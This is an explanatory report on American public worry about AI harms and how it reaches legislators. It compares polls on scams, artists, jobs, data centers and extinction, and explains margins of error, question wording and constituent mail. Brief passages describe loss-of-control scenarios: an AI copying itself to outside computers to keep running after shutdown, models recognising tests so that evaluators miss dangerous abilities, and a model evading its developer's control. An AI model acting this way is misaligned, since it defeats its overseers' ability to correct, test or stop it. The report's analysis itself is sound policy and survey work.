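# Public worry about AI catastrophe, art, scams and jobs, and what legislators hear from constituents

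## The harms people fear from AI, and how a worry reaches a legislator

People worry about very different harms from artificial intelligence (AI). Some fear voice-cloning scams or losing their work to software. Artists object to companies that train image generators on their pictures without paying. Residents near data centers fear higher power bills, and a sizeable minority of the public thinks advanced systems could escape human control or kill everyone. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 57% of U.S. adults in an October poll called AI bad for society, and about two-thirds opposed building new data centers.

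Legislators learn of these worries through polls, letters, emails, calls, meetings and organized campaigns. Anyone who works for a legislator, reports on one or tries to persuade one needs to know what people in the district think about AI and whether the feedback the office receives reflects it. That feedback can be very unrepresentative. For example, an office might receive 200 emails about human extinction and none about a phone scam that emptied several local bank accounts, in a week when most worried residents of the district are thinking about their jobs.

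### Near-term harm and catastrophic risk

A near-term harm is damage that AI is already causing or that people widely expect it to cause soon. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Extinction risk, which many writers call existential risk, is the catastrophic risk that humanity dies out.

Fraud is the near-term harm with the clearest official count. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 counted AI-related scams separately for the first time, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Scammers cloned voices, invented social media profiles and forged identity documents. These losses were about 4% of the $20.9 billion that victims reported to the FBI that year. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) treats the $893 million as a minimum, which is sensible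 because victims who never learn that the voice on the phone was AI-generated can't report the scam as AI fraud.

The evidence on creative work is patchier. In a survey by the Association of Photographers, a British professional body, 58% of respondents said they had lost work to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. But only about 600 of some 3,000 members answered, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), so roughly 350 photographers reported a loss. If none of the members who didn't answer had lost work, the true share would be about 12%. A Japanese survey of manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers asked about income instead of commissions, and about 12% reported a loss, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Data on artists' behavior is better evidence because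 it doesn't depend on who answers a survey. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site where illustrators post their work. Artists who drew subjects that AI images had flooded, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads more than other artists did.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to guide, found no effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Its evidence dates from before December 2025. The public is also worried about future job losses, and 65% of adults in the ABC News poll saw a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs.

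Environmental harm is a more local worry. A data center may draw on the same water and electricity supply as the houses around it, and the neighbors may first notice it as a larger bill. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, asked 960 Americans to explain their view of generative AI's impact. Without being prompted, people raised environmental harm in 11.6% of answers, nearly as often as job losses at 12.8%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* dropped both the environment and copyright when it narrowed its scope to emerging risks, so expert priorities overlap only in part with those of constituents.

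Loss of control is the standard example of catastrophic risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. For example, a system would be out of control if it copied itself to outside computers and kept running after its developer tried to shut it down. The report judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the necessary abilities, but that judgement is less reliable now, after a year of rapid progress. It also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability.

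### Where the line blurs

Hacking is both a near-term harm and a potential catastrophe. Criminal groups already use AI in their attacks, and an attack on hospitals or a power grid could kill a great many people. In the ABC News poll, 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the highest figure ABC reported for any risk. It is unclear from the question whether they were thinking of a stolen password or a national blackout.

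California's legislators had to draw a line, and they drew it by size. SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In the text given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the incident must also involve certain conduct by the model:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
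- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Theft here includes theft by false pretense, so fraud can count as a catastrophe in California if one model acting on its own takes more than a billion dollars in a single incident. The $893 million in the FBI's figures does not qualify because it is the total from thousands of separate scams. California's definition is wider than the one above, which covers only mass death or permanent loss of control.

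Mass unemployment falls outside the California law, however many people lose their work, because nothing on the law's list of conduct covers it. Worry about it can still extend beyond near-term harm. A bookkeeper who expects to lose her job next spring has a near-term worry. Her neighbor may fear an economy that no longer needs human workers, in which ordinary people have permanently lost their bargaining power, which is close to a fear of losing control. Both might write "AI is taking our jobs" to the same office. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages.

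Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) point out in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix four separate scales: how advanced the AI system is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they could be. A cyberattack using today's models, for example, needs no new technology, could happen soon and is relatively certain, but its effects could be extreme. It therefore helps anyone reading constituents' mail to record the harm each person names first, and decide later whether to classify it as near-term or long-term.

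### The split of 2023

Researchers noticed two camps, one focused on near-term concerns about AI and the other on long-term ones, well before the public did. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) described a "fuzzy split" between these concerns and warned that a perceived division could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The division became public in 2023. In January three illustrators sued the makers of image generators, including Stability AI and Midjourney, for using their work without permission. Hollywood's writers went on strike in May and its actors in July, and both unions demanded limits on the studios' use of AI. On May 30, four weeks into the writers' strike, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's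 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta signed.

The statement was deliberately short. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion. Critics answered that society should deal first with harms that already exist, such as biased systems, according to TechTarget's *A look at 'risk of extinction from AI' statement*. A related claim, the distraction hypothesis, holds that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from near-term harms. This claim predates the statement. In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone reported that the near-term camp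 called long-term concerns a distraction from real problems. The widely circulated statement mentioned only extinction, but its organizers had not asked anyone to choose between addressing that risk and addressing existing harms. Their press release called it crucial to address the damage people were already feeling, and their director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks.

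### Concern, salience and willingness to act

Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue when asked. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with others, and whether they raise it unprompted. Willingness to act is whether they would give up an evening, donate money or cast a vote because of it.

People can be worried about a risk when asked about it, yet rarely bring it up themselves. When ABC News and its partners asked adults specifically about job loss, 65% saw a high risk. When Li and colleagues asked people to explain their view of AI's impact in their own words, 12.8% of answers mentioned job losses, and 42.9% contained only praise. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the questions differed and the second sample came from Prolific, an online panel of paid volunteers, most of whom used generative AI. The second survey also offers a cleaner comparison.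 After its participants read short scenarios about a fictional chatbot, they brought up financial and physical dangers that they had seldom mentioned in their general answers. The scenarios made them think of risks they would not have raised unaided. Constituents get no such prompt before they write to a legislator unless a campaign sends one.

Willingness to act is the least studied of the three. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and sorted the terms they used into perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust. Only acceptance concerns behavior directly, but it means willingness to use AI, which is a poor guide to political action. In the ABC News poll, half of adults said AI was good for them personally, even though a majority called it bad for society, so a resident who uses a chatbot may still write a letter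 opposing the local data center.

### Five steps from a worry to a legislator

A worry reaches a legislator through the office's mail in five steps. A person has the worry, thinks a legislator can do something about it, and contacts the office. Staff then log the message, and the legislator reads a summary. Residents can skip some of these steps by going to a town hall or private meeting, but few do.

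People cannot worry about a harm they have not noticed. Participants in the survey by Li and colleagues readily spotted false or clumsy output but seldom mentioned how developers collect training data. An illustrator knows that a company may have copied her portfolio, but most of her neighbors have no reason to think about it, so their silence is weak evidence that they would approve.

Many worried people never think of their legislator. Asked who should address the harms of generative AI, 48.9% of participants named regulators or government and 46.7% named AI companies, with some naming both, so roughly half did not mention government. A fraud victim is likely to call the bank first. An opponent of a data center may need to contact the county board, which decides on land use, and a letter to Congress would go to the wrong body. Others don't contact a legislator because they feel resigned.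 One participant thought scientists might form a council, then added that the tech industry could run right over consumers anyway.

Constituent contact is any message, call or visit from a resident to the legislator who represents them. It takes time and some confidence, and the people who have both are not representative of the district. Campaigns make contact easier by supplying a form message, which many people send with little or no change. This brings in residents who would otherwise have stayed silent, but only on subjects that someone has organized a campaign about.

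Staff in a legislator's office have to file each message under a heading, and messages about AI fit under several. A complaint about image generators can go under copyright, one about layoffs under labor and one about a data center under energy, so no single heading shows how many people wrote about AI. Staff may treat a request for help after a voice-cloning scam as casework (help with a constituent's personal problem) and leave it out of the count of opinions.

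Legislators usually see a mail report, in which staff summarize incoming messages. The report favors subjects with many messages and a clear request, such as a vote on a numbered bill. A line such as "AI regulation: 40 in favor" omits the reasons, so a voice actor who wants payment and a father who fears for his children's lives are counted the same way.

These losses compound, and they affect some worries more than others. Take 10,000 adults whose views match the ABC News poll. Of these, 6,500 see a high risk of mass job loss and 3,300 see a high risk of human extinction. Suppose, with invented rates, that one in 500 of the first group writes to the office about it, while a campaign persuades one in 100 of the second to write. The office receives 13 messages about jobs and 33 about extinction. If staff file five of the job messages under unemployment benefits, the mail report shows about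 four times as many messages about extinction as about jobs, in a district where about twice as many people fear for jobs. The staff can't estimate the district's views from the mail without knowing the rate at which each group writes, which the mail doesn't show.

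## Asking people which AI harms worry them

Polls avoid the main weakness of constituent mail because they include people who would never write to a legislator. But pollsters write the questions and usually the answers too, and their choices can greatly change the result. In March 2026, 80% of adults told Quinnipiac University that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). About two weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked adult citizens to select all the feelings they had about advances in AI from a list, and only 47% selected "concerned".

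The two polls, taken two weeks apart, differ by 33 points because they asked about concern differently, not because public worry fell. A mildly uneasy person asked to choose a level of concern will probably pick "somewhat concerned". On YouGov's list, the same person could select "cautious", as 54% did, or "skeptical", as 38% did, without selecting "concerned". Anyone who quotes a poll to a legislator should also quote the question.

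### Rating each harm separately

In the simplest format, pollsters describe one harm at a time and ask people how large the risk is or how concerned they are about it. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 adults on October 9-13 through an online panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling. The share who saw a high risk was 73% for hacking, 65% for mass job loss, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% for greater economic inequality and 33% for human extinction.

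Ratings let people express several worries at once, which is useful because the public has several. The drawback is that people can rate every harm as a high risk without choosing between them. Majorities called four of these five harms a high risk, and a resident who gives that answer for all five doesn't tell her legislator which one to work on first.

Small differences in wording can also change the order of the harms. ABC asked about jobs in general, while The Center Square's *Poll* asked 2,585 registered voters in June about AI replacing them at work. In that poll, 36% were very concerned and 34% somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found almost the same levels of concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% of adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

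Job loss looks about twice as worrying as extinction when pollsters ask about risk and everyone's jobs, but about equally worrying when they ask about concern and people's own jobs. Neither result is the correct one, since a nurse may expect AI to eliminate many jobs but feel secure in hers, and a retired voter has no job to lose. In March, 70% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but some of them may not be personally worried.

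### Why 73% and 33% need not conflict

In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents chose one of the two levels of concern about human survival. Two weeks later, only 33% in the ABC poll saw a high risk of extinction. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that one poll was wrong or that people had calmed down, because the polls measured different things: concern about a risk and belief that the risk is high.

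Both results could come from the same people with the same opinions. Among 100 adults who answered both questions in line with the polls, 38 would tell Quinnipiac they are very concerned, 35 somewhat concerned, and 25 not so concerned or not concerned at all, while 2 would have no opinion. On ABC's question, 33 would see a high risk of extinction, and all 33 could be among the 38 who are very concerned. The other five could think extinction is less likely but be very concerned because it would be so terrible. The 35 who are somewhat concerned could think there is some risk, but not a high one.

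This is possible because concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Homeowners buy fire insurance without thinking their houses will probably burn down. Quinnipiac's wording was also easier to agree with, since a system that "could potentially threaten" survival may never do any damage.

It is fairer to compare the strongest answer in each poll: 38% very concerned against 33% who saw a high risk. To judge whether that five-point gap is more than chance, one needs the margin of error. This is the range around a poll's figure that would contain the true figure in about 95 of 100 similar polls, if the only source of error were the luck of who ended up in the sample. For a simple random sample the formula is

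margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people in the sample. Pollsters usually set p at 0.5, which gives the largest margin.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults about AI in June and July. The formula for the margin of error gives 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,320), or 2.7 percentage points. But Annenberg, like most pollsters, weighted its answers, counting some people more heavily so that the sample matched the population in age, education and other characteristics. Weighting makes the results less precise, and pollsters express this loss as a design effect, here 1.67. Multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.67 gives 3.5 points, which matches Annenberg's published margin of ±3.48. The survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 790 people.

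The margin of error on the gap between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. The ABC poll's margin was ±2 points, or ±2.8 for questions that only half the sample answered. Quinnipiac's March poll had a margin of ±3.3, according to *Public Anxiety Surges as AI Integration Outpaces Trust, New Poll Finds*. If its September poll was about as precise, the margin on the gap is at most √(2.8² + 3.3²), or 4.3 points. The five-point gap is slightly larger than that, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it, but the difference in wording easily could. The polls therefore don't establish that fear of extinction fell between September and October.

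### Forced choice

In September the Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults to choose which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those asked, 52% chose humans, 33% chose AI agents, 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would happen.

This format measures priorities better than ratings do, but it makes the less popular option look like something people aren't worried about. Many of the 52% must also worry about autonomous AI, since 73% in the same poll were concerned about a threat to human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) also found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. One of Quinnipiac's computer scientists concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about misuse by humans. The question doesn't measure how much more worried they were, because someone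 only slightly more worried about misuse gave the same answer as someone who thought rogue AI was nonsense.

It is also a coincidence that 33% chose autonomous agents in this poll and 33% saw a high risk of extinction in ABC's poll. An autonomous agent could do serious harm without killing everyone, and some people who fear extinction may expect a human to cause it using AI.

Support for pausing AI development depends heavily on which options the pollster offers. A September poll for *Politico* asked whether AI was "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks, or whether development should continue because of the benefits. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% favored a pause and 31% favored continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options on the same subject that month. In its poll, 30% said companies should stop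 developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% said they should slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Some people who favored a pause in the *Politico* poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered.

A middle option in a survey question can attract people who are torn as well as people who don't care. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. If Pew had left out the middle option, that 37% would have had to pick a side or skip the question.

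Forced-choice questions can also suggest a conflict between things that people want together. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that when Quinnipiac asked whether safety or staying at the forefront of AI innovation was more important, 81% chose safety and 14% chose innovation. Yet Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about half of adults in another September poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation. A legislator who took the 14% as the total support for innovation would greatly underestimate it.

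### Choosing from a list

Ranking questions ask people to put harms in order or, more often, to pick their top one or top three. They are useful for an office with limited time, but the results depend on which other options are listed. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes an earlier *Politico* poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job loss. The two electricity worries together drew 53%. Merging them and splitting job loss into "losing my job" and "my children not finding one" would have made the gap look even wider without any change in opinion.

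A ranking of harms doesn't show how worried people are about any of them. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to select up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, and 55% selected nuclear war. Some of them may think extinction is almost impossible and nuclear war is just the least unlikely cause.

### Answers in people's own words

Open-ended questions give people no list of harms to choose from, so they measure which worries come to mind. Of all poll responses, the answers are the closest to what a constituent might write in a letter. They also catch worries that pollsters forgot to include. A major theme of the open-ended answers in Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* was that people would no longer be able to tell real content from fake. One man over 65 wrote that AI would "make everything visual less likely to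 be trustworthy". None of the five risks reported from the ABC poll covers this worry. Another theme was the decline of human skills and critical thinking, which resembles ABC's item about making one's own decisions.

The weakness of open questions is that it's hard to know why someone didn't mention a risk. The survey by Li and colleagues suggests that people leave out risks they recognize as soon as someone describes them. Open answers also favor people who write easily and topics that were in the news that week.

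Coders then have to sort the answers into categories, and many answers don't fit just one. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press in an article published by Fortune that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He then brought up the film "Terminator", in which robots kill everybody, and said people relate to it. A coder who recorded only his first answer would count him as worried about jobs, while one who recorded every harm he mentioned would also count him as worried about catastrophe. The percentages for both harms would depend on which rule the coders used.

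### Probability estimates

Most public polls that ask about the chance of catastrophe use words instead of numbers. The *Politico* poll, conducted online by Public First among 2,064 adults on September 13-15, asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reports that 17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

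These words mean different things to different people. One respondent might call a 5% chance of human extinction "significant", because nobody would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. Another might reserve the word for anything above 50%. Some people may also be estimating what AI *could* do rather than what it *will* do, so some of the 17% may be almost certain only that destruction is possible. And because the question sets no deadline, one person may be thinking of the next five years and another of the next five centuries.

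Asking for a percentage would solve the first of these problems but create another, because some people answer "50%" when they mean they have no idea. A good question would give a date, define the outcome and allow people to say they don't know.

Still, the four polls below agree fairly well once their strongest answers are separated from their milder ones.

| Poll | When, in 2026 | Subject of the question | Strongest answers | Including milder answers |
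|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | October 9-13 | Risk of human extinction | 33% high risk | Not reported |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned | 73% at least somewhat |
| *Politico*, in The Express Tribune | September 13-15 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 37% almost certain or significant | 63% at least moderate |
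| *The Argument* | May 29-June 3 | Likelihood that AI causes human extinction | 27% likely | Not reported |

The last row comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that Jain (2026) presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, for the magazine *The Argument*. A one-sentence summary for a briefing could be that roughly a third of Americans see a serious risk of human extinction from AI and about two-thirds see at least some. The news may have inflated the autumn figures. The *Politico* poll took place shortly after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down together. About half of its respondents thought AI leaders believed their own warnings of extinction, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

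### Differences by party and age

The gap between the parties depends on the harm. In the ABC News poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk of hacking and of mass job loss. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions (68% to 55%), of extinction (40% to 24%) and of economic inequality (66% to 36%). Inequality divided the parties long before AI, so part of that 30-point gap may have little to do with AI.

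Margins of error are larger for a single party than for the whole sample. If only 350 Democrats and 350 Republicans answered the question about extinction, the simple formula would give about ±5 points for each party and ±7 for the gap between them, so a 16-point gap would still exceed the margin of error. A national poll can't describe a single congressional district, because a sample of 2,545 contains only about six people from each of the 435 districts.

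Party gaps can also shrink when polls ask people what they want done about AI rather than how they feel about it. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults on September 24-28, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view. But similar shares of both parties, about eight in ten adults overall, wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. Democrats gave more weight to the environment and Republicans to competition with other countries.

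In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Landymore notes that the two groups were about equally likely to call it almost certain. A Republican office that receives a message about extinction therefore has no good reason to assume it came from a Democrat.

Younger adults are more negative about AI overall, even though they are often heavy users of it. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, and Gallup (2026) found that young adults' views had worsened the most this year. Among the 1,001 registered voters Fox News (2026) polled in April, those under 30 were more likely to say AI hurts than helps in every area on the list. Voters aged 65 and over said the same of every area except global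 competitiveness.

Older people also worry about AI. Texas Scorecard reported that general concern was similar in every age group in Quinnipiac's March poll. Change Research found that older voters and women were especially likely to bring up misinformation. A legislator's office that hears mainly from retirees might easily conclude that its district worries more about fake videos than about careers.

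### How the public's order compares with experts'

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent survey of experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they questioned 272 AI experts from several countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts scored 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for the harm they expected over five years if nobody took extra precautions.

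Three risks tied for the highest average, 3.49: AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The concentration of power in a few hands came next at 3.47, followed by false information at 3.44. These differences are too small for the order of the top five to mean much.

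Both groups ranked hacking near the top. When each expert chose three top concerns from the 24 risks, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. That share is modest, but it is about double the 12.5% that each risk would get if experts chose at random.

The public and the experts differed most clearly on job loss. It was the public's second-highest risk in the ABC poll. The experts rated inequality and unemployment as a single item, which missed their top five for severity. But it was one of only five risks to which they gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

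The experts were also divided about people relying on AI to make decisions for them, which 62% of the public saw as a high risk. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what worried experts. Overreliance is a plausible example, because its harm is hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

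The expert and public figures on catastrophe measure different things. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% over five years, while a third of the public see a high risk of extinction. The expert study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to institutions, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify. An earlier forecasting tournament, which Saeri and colleagues cite, put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, an estimate someone could accept and still be very concerned.

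Experts who study AI risk may also differ from other AI experts, and they rated severity only for the risks they knew best, an option the ABC poll did not give the public. It is better to ask both groups the same questions, as Elon University's *Poll* (2025) did with 1,005 adults and several hundred experts. The public was considerably more negative than the experts about AI's effect on curiosity, creativity and decision-making, and was also more likely to answer "don't know".

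### Sponsors and leading wording

Advocacy groups pay for many polls about AI and publish the results that help them, so the questions need a closer look even when the numbers are accurate. In September 2025, Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, and 63% said yes. The question's examples were developing biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons and blackmailing users. Someone who had never thought about AI and weapons was told about the connection and then asked whether it was possible. The word "could" made it even harder to say no. The result shows that most people find these dangers plausible once someone describes them, but it is weak evidence of how many were already worried.

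A question can be equally one-sided without any alarming examples. A survey for the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) included two statements that differed only in whether they said using AI in science and technology would have unintended outcomes that are harmful or valuable. In the survey, 69.5% at least somewhat agreed with the "harmful" version and 51.7% with the "valuable" version.

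Seven in ten Americans expect AI to bring unexpected harm, and most expect it to bring unexpected benefits. A campaign for regulation could accurately report only the first result, and an AI company only the second. If the same people rated both statements, at least 21% must have agreed with both, because the two figures add up to 121%. The university published both results, so readers can see that the public leans toward expecting harm but is far from unanimous.

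Some poll questions mention a drawback so that people don't agree too easily. In September, 86% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That is stronger evidence of support than agreement with a question that mentions no drawback. But the many people who think AI is moving too fast may not see slower development as a drawback. A question that mentioned higher prices or lost jobs would be a harder test of support.

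Sponsorship is also a poor guide to technical quality. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), from an American advocacy group, gives a margin of ±4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters. The simple formula, which ignores weighting, gives ±3.1, so the published margin appears to include the precision lost to weighting. Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives ±2.2 points for 2,000 adults, the same as the simple formula, although the pollster weighted the sample. The *Politico* poll, which no advocacy group commissioned, also gives the simple formula's margin for a weighted sample. A published margin can therefore be small only because the pollster left out the effect of weighting.

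An office that receives a sponsored poll should ask for the full questionnaire, including questions the sponsor didn't publicize. Respondents will probably express more support for regulation if they are asked about it after ten questions about AI disasters than if they are asked about it alone.

### The missing questions about art and scams

The five risks that ABC News reported don't include fraud or harm to artists. General polls tend to group harms into broad subjects such as jobs, privacy and the economy, which hides both worries. An illustrator who has lost commissions can say she is worried about jobs, but if the poll has no question on copying, she can't say that she objects to a company training AI on her portfolio. A retiree who fears a phone call from a scammer using a cloned voice has even fewer options. The closest item on ABC's list is hacking, but a scammer can persuade someone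 to send money without breaking into a computer.

The closest available evidence covers only part of the worry about scams or about art. The fear of deepfakes that people described to Change Research in their own words overlaps with fear of scams, but it also includes political propaganda and fake news photographs. On art, Li and colleagues describe an earlier study by Oppenlaender and colleagues, who asked people about systems that generate images from text. Participants were generally aware that the systems might displace workers, but they often overlooked risks to themselves as users, such as legal trouble over copyright. This is evidence of what people notice, but it doesn't show how many care whether artists are paid.

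The experts did have a separate item for fraud and scams, and they rated finance and insurance as highly vulnerable to it. Across all 24 risks, they gave arts and entertainment lower vulnerability scores than most sectors. Saeri and colleagues attribute low scores like these to lower use of AI in those sectors, but that explanation doesn't seem to fit illustrators who compete with image generators.

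An office that wants to know will have to ask its own questions, and it can borrow the best features of the polls above. For scams, it could ask how concerned people are that someone will use AI to imitate a relative's voice and ask them for money. For art, it could ask how concerned they are about companies using artists' work to train AI without permission. It should include job loss and extinction in the same list, offer the same answer choices for all four harms, and randomize their order so that the results are comparable.

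The phrase "without permission" in the art question already suggests wrongdoing. A better design would give half the sample that wording and tell the other half only that companies train AI on pictures they find online. If the two halves gave similar answers, the office could be fairly confident that the concern didn't depend on the phrase. Before asking for any of these ratings, the survey should ask people to name their biggest worry about AI in their own words, because their answers won't be unprompted once they have read the list.

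## How much AI matters beside other issues, and how that has changed

Even a well-worded question about AI measures only how people feel about AI. To decide whether to spend the week on AI or on grocery prices, a legislator also needs to know AI's salience, meaning how much it matters to people compared with other issues. Concern about AI is widespread, but its salience still seems fairly low. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey.

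### Ways to measure salience

The best-known method is a single open-ended question. Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" According to *Government, immigration top Americans' concerns* (2026), 29% of adults in February named government or political leadership, 20% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 8% inflation or high prices. AI was not among these top four answers, so at most 8% of adults named it.

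The answers can change quickly. Immigration's share was 19% in December, 10% in January and 20% in February, so the January figure alone would have been misleadingly low. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks the answers monthly, which shows whether a rise lasts.

The question probably misses some worry about AI. A truck driver who fears self-driving trucks may answer "jobs", and a resident who blames a data center for her electricity bill may answer "prices". Coders would have no reason to count either answer as being about AI. The word "today" also discourages answers about the future, so someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years could reasonably name a different problem as today's most important.

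Small shares are hard to track as well. Suppose 2% of a sample of 1,000 name AI one month and 3% the next. That would be a 50% increase, but the margin of error on the change is about 1.4 points, so the increase could easily be chance. An office that wants to follow AI's share should average several months.

Pollsters can also offer a list of issues and ask people to rank them or rate their importance. The drawback of rating importance, as with rating risk, is that people can rate everything highly. In 2018 the researchers Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about 13 problems that AI could cause, from invasions of privacy to failures of critical AI systems. All 13 received average ratings between "somewhat important" and "very important", and the highest average was only 0.15 points above the lowest.

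A third approach is to ask which issues will decide people's votes. This is closest to what an elected official wants to know, but people don't always know what decides their votes, and many would support the same party whatever it did about AI. Asking after an election is no easier. In late November, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,623 citizens why Democrats had won control of Congress, but answers to a question like that are people's theories about other voters.

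### How a common worry can rank low

In a hypothetical district of 100 voters, 80 worry about AI. Fifty of the 80 worry more about prices, 27 worry more about health care, and three worry about AI most. If a pollster asked all 100 voters to name the most important problem, 3% would name AI. An issue that only ten voters care about would get 10% if all ten put it first.

Both figures for AI are correct. The 80% is the share of people who might be pleased or annoyed by what their legislator does about AI, and the 3% is the share who would put it ahead of every other issue. An issue that most people rank third can rise quickly if something dramatic happens, because those people already think it is a problem.

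AP-NORC's polling shows the same pattern. Eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, but they were rating goals within AI policy and didn't have to weigh AI against the cost of living. When AP-NORC did compare issues, AI ranked well behind.

### AI's low rank in 2018 and 2023

Well before chatbots became popular, Zhang and Dafoe asked people to judge the likelihood and impact of 15 global risks, including "harmful consequences of AI". Each person rated only some of the risks, and about 570 people rated the AI risk.

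On average, people gave AI a 45% likelihood, which tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of the 15. Natural disasters were highest at 69%, followed by cyberattacks at 68%. AI's average impact score was 2.29, and only a failure to address climate change scored lower, at 2.25. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives a rough measure of how serious people thought each risk was:

- AI: 0.45 × 2.29 = 1.03
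- synthetic biology: 0.45 × 2.33 = 1.05
- weapons of mass destruction: 0.49 × 3.04 = 1.49
- natural disasters: 0.69 × 2.87 = 1.98

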